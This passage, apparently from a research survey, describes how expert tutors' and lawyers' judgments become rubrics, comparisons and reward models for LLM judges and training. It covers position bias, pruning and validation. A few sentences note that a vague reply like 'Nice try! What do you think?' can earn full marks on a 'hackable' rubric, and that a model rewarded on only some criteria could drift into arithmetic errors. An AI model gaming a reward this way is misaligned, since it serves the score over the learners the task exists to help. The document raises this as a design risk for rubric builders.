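
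| What the graders had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. No people graded the answers, so the experiment measures how consistent the models were, not whether they were right.

The result probably doesn't carry over to tutoring, where there is no official reply to a pupil who answers 99. The closest match in Lin's study is a group of six questions, mostly free writing, for which the exam boards had published no criteria and at most a reference answer. The graders gave nearly every answer to these questions the same mark. Criteria matter more in such tasks, but Lin's experiment on removing criteria didn't include any tasks of this kind.

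The way a rubric presents its criteria also affects the result. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that examples and added context tended to increase models' agreement with human graders, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. For one essay question, adding context and three scored examples raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with people's scores for the quality of ideas from 0.474 to 0.552. The same changes left Llama 3.1's correlation at 0.552. A poor result for one rubric and one model is therefore weak evidence against written criteria in general.

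### Applying criteria to both outputs together

The ties in the lawyers' scores suggest using criteria differently, by asking which of two outputs meets each one better. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 3,785 pairs of computer programs, with both programs in a pair written for the same request. People had compared the programs in each pair, and the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to predict whether they preferred one or called it a tie.

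| How the model judged | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| No written criteria | 60.4% |
| Simple criteria, applied to each program separately | 47.5% to 50.3% |
| Refined criteria, applied to each program separately | 51.2% to 55.0% |
| Refined criteria, applied to both programs together | 61.8% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the same procedure generated and refined the criteria in both. The ranges cover results from different prompts and ways of combining the verdicts.

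When the model judged the programs separately, it could answer only yes or no to each criterion. If both programs passed, the criterion couldn't separate them, even if one was clearly better. The same problem arises with the tutor's replies. Reply A asks for 6 times 9 and then the total, while reply E gives 54 and asks the pupil to add 2. Both would pass a yes-or-no criterion that the reply leave the pupil something to find, but anyone comparing them can see that A leaves more.

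Comparisons can also be biased by the order in which the options appear. Li and colleagues found that the model favoured the program shown first on 44.4% of criteria and the one shown second on 31.5%. They repeated each judgment with the order reversed and discarded verdicts that changed, which removed about a third of the verdicts and nearly all of the bias.

The criteria improved accuracy in predicting people's choices by only 1.4 percentage points over using none, even when the model applied them to both programs together. Guidance drawn from people's choices helped more. A language model wrote this guidance after examining a separate set of cases for considerations that people seemed to weigh differently from the judge. With the guidance and no criteria, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.4%. The full method, which combined the criteria with the guidance and discarded unstable verdicts, reached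 66.3%.

A model also wrote all the criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts' own criteria would work when applied to both programs together. Cope and colleagues' study of law exams partly addresses this, since the professors' rubrics worked about equally well whether scripts were graded together or separately. A detailed rubric with many points to award may already distinguish most scripts.

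### The missing comparisons

Each of these experiments tests part of the choice between asking experts for criteria and learning from what they do:

| Comparison | Where it has been run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores against pairwise choices, for judging | Legal work (Yang and colleagues) | The lawyers applied rubrics that other people had written |
| Interview framework against guidance inferred from replies | Mathematics tutoring (Cho and colleagues) | The framework kept little of the interviews |
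| Criteria applied separately against together | Programs (Li and colleagues) | No expert supplied the criteria |
| Rubric rewards against preference-based reward models, for training | Instruction following (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Expert work may have fewer requirements that anyone can state |

Yang and colleagues believe their dataset is the first from a highly skilled field in which the same group of experts provided both rubric scores and preferences on the same tasks. They didn't train reward models on it, but other researchers could train one on each kind of judgment and compare the two on new tasks. That comparison would not test elicitation, because none of the 51 lawyers who provided the judgments had to state their own standards.

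None of these studies compares full critical decision interviews, think-aloud recordings or repertory grids with a reward model trained on the same experts' comparisons. In an experiment on tutoring, each tutor could explain her standard and choose between replies. Researchers would turn her explanations into criteria, train a reward model on her choices, and test which better predicts her verdicts on new replies. The new replies should come from a different model and include pairs in which the shorter reply is better. Half the tutors should make their choices before explaining their standards, and people who have never taught should follow the same procedure for comparison.

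The experiment would also need to give each method the same amount of expert time. At the lawyers' pace, an expert could make about 62 comparisons in the time a two-hour interview takes, far fewer than the 900 Christiano and colleagues used to train a backflip. Tutoring replies are much shorter than legal memos, so a tutor could make several times as many. The experiment would also need to count the time an analyst spends coding the interviews.

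## Turning elicited material into a specification a model can follow

A developer can combine interviews, contrasts and comparisons, because they supply different parts of a specification. Where their results conflict, the analyst knows what to ask the expert next.

### Converting the material

The tutor's remarks and choices in this section are illustrations, like those before.

| Elicited material | What it becomes | Example from the tutor |
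|---|---|---|
| A cue from the interview | A condition | "It wasn't 66" becomes "Explains the order of operations only if the pupil's answer shows they got it wrong" |
| A construct from the grid | A criterion with a boundary | "Hands over the answer / makes the pupil find it" becomes "States no result the pupil hasn't already written" |
| A borderline case | A worked example | A reply that gives 54, marked unacceptable, next to one that asks for 6 times 9, marked acceptable |
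| A preference she can't explain | Comparisons | She chooses reply A over reply D |

An expert's wording of a standard may not match the expert's verdicts. The tutor's test was "There's a number they have to write that I haven't written." Reply E, which gives 54, passes this test because the pupil still has to write 56, but she accepts it only if the pupil has already worked out 54. The criterion in the table therefore follows her verdicts instead of her wording. The analyst should read the criterion back to her before using it.

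A condition also has to depend on information in the model's input. The tutor suspected a guess partly because the answer 99 arrived within seconds. If the model receives the messages without their times, the developer must either add the times or drop the condition.

### A draft rubric and forty comparisons

The analyst takes two requirements from the table and adds a third that was missing from it, that everything in the reply must be correct. Replies A and D, which the tutor rated 5 and 4, meet all three. The other replies, which she rated 1 or 2, fail because B and E state results and C explains a rule the pupil may not have broken. The rubric therefore separates the good replies from the bad ones, but it can't rank A above D.

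This agreement proves little, since the analyst wrote the rubric from these replies. The tutor therefore compares 40 new pairs of replies, written by a different model for other pupils. In 16 pairs, both replies pass or both fail, so the rubric doesn't distinguish between them. In the other 24, only one reply passes, and she prefers the failing reply in 10 of these.

If the expert's choices match her real preferences 75% of the time, she would contradict even a perfect rubric in about six of the 24 pairs. The analyst first checks how the LLM judge applied the criteria, which takes none of the expert's time, and finds two mistakes. The expert then sees the other eight disputed pairs again, mixed in with different ones, and changes her mind on three. Five disagreements remain, but choosing against her real preferences both times would explain only one or two (24 × 0.25² = 1.5).

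| What the analyst finds | Next question or step | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In four of the five pairs, the pupil has failed at 6 times 9 twice, and she prefers the reply that gives 54 | Show her the same replies after only one failed attempt | She prefers the reply that asks | Add "unless the pupil has tried that step twice" |
| In the fifth pair, no criterion explains her choice | "How do these two differ?" | "I just like that one" | None; keep the pair as a comparison |
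| The judge failed two replies for repeating a 54 that the pupil had written | No question needed | – | Add a worked example of this case |
| In several undecided pairs, the pupil answered 66, and she prefers a question to an explanation | "What does the question do that the explanation doesn't?" | "They might spot it themselves" | Add "Asks about the order before explaining it" |

The analyst then needs new pairs to test the exception, because the cases that suggested it can't also confirm it. The process can stop when the expert disagrees with the rubric about as often as she disagrees with her own earlier judgments.

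Forty comparisons are far too few to train a reliable reward model, but a developer can put some in the prompt as examples. With several hundred more, the developer could train a reward model on pairs in which both replies meet the requirements, and use it only to rank replies that meet them. A friendly tone then couldn't compensate for giving away the answer, but the expert's choices would still determine how much tone matters. The list of requirements should stay short, because Spangher and colleagues found that putting more emphasis on stated criteria lost some of the preference people can't articulate.

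### How larger projects write criteria

For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test set, 262 physicians produced rubrics with 48,562 distinct criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the benchmark's own rubrics. Perhaps people list more requirements than they would meet in a single answer. A developer should therefore score the expert's own work with her rubric. If the tutor's replies fail, she can say whether the criteria are too strict or her replies fall short of her own standard.

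*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise what kind of problem they face at work. To develop the criteria, Maloo starts with sessions much like critical decision interviews. Practitioners go through a task and explain what they would notice first, what mistakes are common, and how a senior person's answer differs from a merely competent one. Three language models draft criteria from the notes, and Maloo selects from them.

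Many of the criteria come from predicted mistakes. One task asks for a performance plan for an engineer who has sued a former employer. If the plan sets goals that depend on colleagues, he can blame them if he fails, so one criterion requires goals he can meet alone. The "likely novice error" column in the tutor's interview could supply criteria in the same way. Maloo also requires criteria to ask for an explanation where just mentioning a point would be too easy, and checks each rubric against imagined answers of different quality. A competent answer should meet all five mandatory criteria, while a superficial one should fail one or two.

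An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

0.40 + 0.35 × (share of "good-to-have" criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of "ideal" criteria met).

This rule prevents points on lesser criteria from offsetting a more important failure, which is how the telling reply won under the tutor's first rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on tasks where it scored zero, so a weighted sum would have given those answers fairly good scores. But the rule also magnifies judging errors. If a judge marks each mandatory criterion correctly 95% of the time, independently, a perfect answer passes all five only 77% of the time. KWBench uses a single model as its judge and has no scores from human experts to show whether experts would pass.

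ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) has stricter rules for wording. Each criterion must cover one requirement, be clearly true or false of an answer, and name the specific content required. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls rubrics of such yes-or-no items "atomic". "Sounds warm" would break these rules, and replacing it with "Doesn't call the pupil careless" would satisfy them but capture little of what the tutor means by warmth. This is a reason to leave tone to comparisons.

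For XpertBench, a language model drafts each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer, then an expert revises it. Another expert in the field reviews every rubric, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. Starting from a model's draft saves time but may steer the expert, so it is safer to get her own list of criteria before showing her the draft. When Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria for feedback on a pupil's algebra mistake, one teacher wanted the reply to point out that the pupil had divided instead of subtracting. One language model's criterion required proper notation and step-by-step calculations, which would favour a reply in which the tutor tells the pupil how to solve the problem.

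### Criteria that weak answers can satisfy

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways a rubric can fail. One is being "hackable", which means a poor answer could easily earn full marks. The tutor's draft is hackable because "Nice try! What do you think?" meets all three original requirements. The analyst can fix this by adding the requirement "Gives the pupil something specific to check or work out", which replies A and D also meet.

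Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues released in October 2026, automates this kind of test. One model deliberately writes answers whose weaknesses the rubric might miss, another looks for faults without seeing the rubric, and the program turns those faults into new criteria. In the first round of revision, this step did the most to align the rubric's rankings of answers with those from expert-written rubrics (the average correlation rose from 0.362 to 0.388).

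The program then prunes the rubric. For each criterion it calculates

pass rate of a stronger model's answers − pass rate of a weaker model's answers,

and deletes the criterion if the result is below −0.10. It also deletes criteria that a language model thinks an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. Pruning reduced the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7 and raised the correlation from 0.395 to 0.408. After a second round it reached 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. That is still a long way from matching the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

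Pruning could delete the criteria that make an expert's standard unusual. Suppose the tutor's most important criterion is that a reply withholds the result of a sum. If the stronger model explains sums more fully, only 40% of its replies might meet that criterion, compared with 60% of the weaker model's. The difference is −0.20, so the program would remove the criterion. A developer can avoid this by comparing replies the tutor preferred with replies she rejected, instead of comparing two models.

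The weights in a rubric also need checking. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. However, five expert roles generated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, and real experts might have agreed with the rubrics' weights. A developer also can't simply ask a language model whether a rubric is sound. When Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of intact rubrics and rubrics with planted faults, it gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound.

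### Validating the result

The analyst should set aside some of the tutor's comparisons before writing any criteria, and use them only to test the finished rubric. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the rubric's accuracy is about nine percentage points. If the tutor's choices match her real preferences 75% of the time, even a perfect rubric would predict only about 75 of the 100 choices, so 70 would be a good result.

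Even if the rubric predicts the tutor's choices between existing replies, a model trained on it may not write good ones. So the tutor should also compare replies the model writes with and without the specification. She shouldn't know which is which or see the rubric while she judges, because judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment reversed their preference depending on whether they saw a rubric. The comparison is fairer if the replies are similar in length.

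A second tutor should then apply the criteria to the same replies. The raw agreement rate can mislead. If both tutors pass 90% of replies, they will agree on about 41 out of 50 by chance, so agreeing on 45 isn't impressive. If they disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, the criterion probably needs rewording. If they agree on that but prefer different replies, they may have different standards, which rewording won't fix.

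### Experts revising criteria for an LLM judge

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online advice, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the criteria, then saw the chatbot's answers alongside an LLM judge's scores. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the criteria's wording, adjusted the scales and added context.

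The experts made only minor edits to the criteria because they couldn't rescore the answers to see whether a change had worked. One expert asked for a way to do this. Several also found it hard to remember that they were evaluating the criteria and not the chatbot. A tool that rescored a few answers after each edit would probably help with both problems.

The experts later found it tedious to score whole conversations, so the developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. Such scores are not expert validation. The technical lead also suspected that a criterion didn't matter if most answers got perfect scores on it. Ignoring such a criterion makes sense when comparing two models, but it is risky in training. Even if every current reply has correct arithmetic, a model rewarded only for other things could start making arithmetic errors.

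Experts may also have reasons to hold back. One worried about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over her work. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their material will go into training, evaluation or a product, and agreeing on who owns it.

### Rules, reasons and worked cases in published documents

AI companies combine several kinds of guidance in the documents that describe how their general-purpose models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can, considerations to weigh in grey areas, and worked examples. Most examples pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one, often for a request near a boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the unacceptable answer starts by asking the user for an ethical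 justification. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and tests models on a broader range of cases.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also retires much of the detailed style guidance and explains how models should use context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The tutor's specification could have the same fault. Pairing reply A with reply B, which gives 56, teaches little, whereas pairing A with E shows where her boundary lies.

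Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on reasons than the previous version did. The Decoder reports that the previous version was mostly a list of principles, and that Anthropic concluded models need to understand why a behaviour matters. The new version keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it also ranks priorities and gives many examples. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to create training data and rank responses. A columnist in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* doubts that explaining the reasons does much to make Claude safe or predictable.

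An expert's reasons are most useful where no criterion applies. Suppose a pupil correctly answers 56 straight away and shows no working. The tutor's rubric covers only replies to mistakes, so it doesn't apply. One of her two reasons for making pupils find the answer again supports asking how the pupil got 56, and the other supports moving on to a new sum. The analyst should show her both replies before writing either reason into the specification.

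### When experts disagree

Of the ten tutors in the earlier example, six wanted the pupil to find the answer and four wanted to teach the rule. The analyst should first check whether the tutors have the same pupil in mind, by giving all ten a case that states whether the pupil has learned the order of operations. If the four would teach the rule only to pupils who haven't learned it, and the six agree, the specification needs a condition: "If the pupil hasn't learned the order of operations, explain it; otherwise ask."

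If they still disagree about the same pupil, the developer can keep both standards as separate rubrics and let each school choose one. This works like a default in OpenAI's document, while correct arithmetic would be a hard rule that no school could switch off. If every pupil must get the same treatment, as in an examination, someone has to choose a single standard.

The tutors' experience is good evidence of how pupils will react to a reply, but it doesn't settle whether a school should value independence over quick mastery of a rule. The overseer should decide that before training starts and record the reason and the objections. If the dispute is about which approach helps pupils solve new sums a week later, a trial would be better than a vote. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely, although representatives of several departments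 still approve the final text.

### The methods compared

The costs below come from the studies in earlier sections where those give figures, and they will vary between fields.

| Method | What it needs from the expert | What it produces | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision interview | Memory of a difficult case she handled | Cues, conditions and rejected options | Routine work, and anything she has forgotten | About two hours, plus three to seven hours of coding per incident |
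| Thinking aloud | Talking while she judges | What she attended to, in order | Whatever she recognises instantly | Long hours of coding by hand, though language models can do much of it |
| Repertory grid and other contrasts | Saying how cases differ, then rating them | Constructs and borderline cases | Features that all the cases share, and most trade-offs | A session with an analyst, and carefully chosen cases |
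| Pairwise comparisons | Choices without reasons | A ranking or a reward model | Her reasons, and whether either option is acceptable | About two minutes each for legal memos; often hundreds of choices |
| Criteria recovered from choices or comments | Past judgments, then a review of the results | Candidate criteria and weights | Which of several overlapping features she relied on | Little expert time, plus controlled pairs to test the criteria |
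| Guidance inferred from her work | Finished examples | General steps to follow | Cues that leave no trace in the work | Little expert time, but many examples |
| Writing a rubric directly | Requirements she can already state | Criteria that others can check | Whatever she doesn't think to mention | Drafting time, a second expert's review and tests with weak answers |
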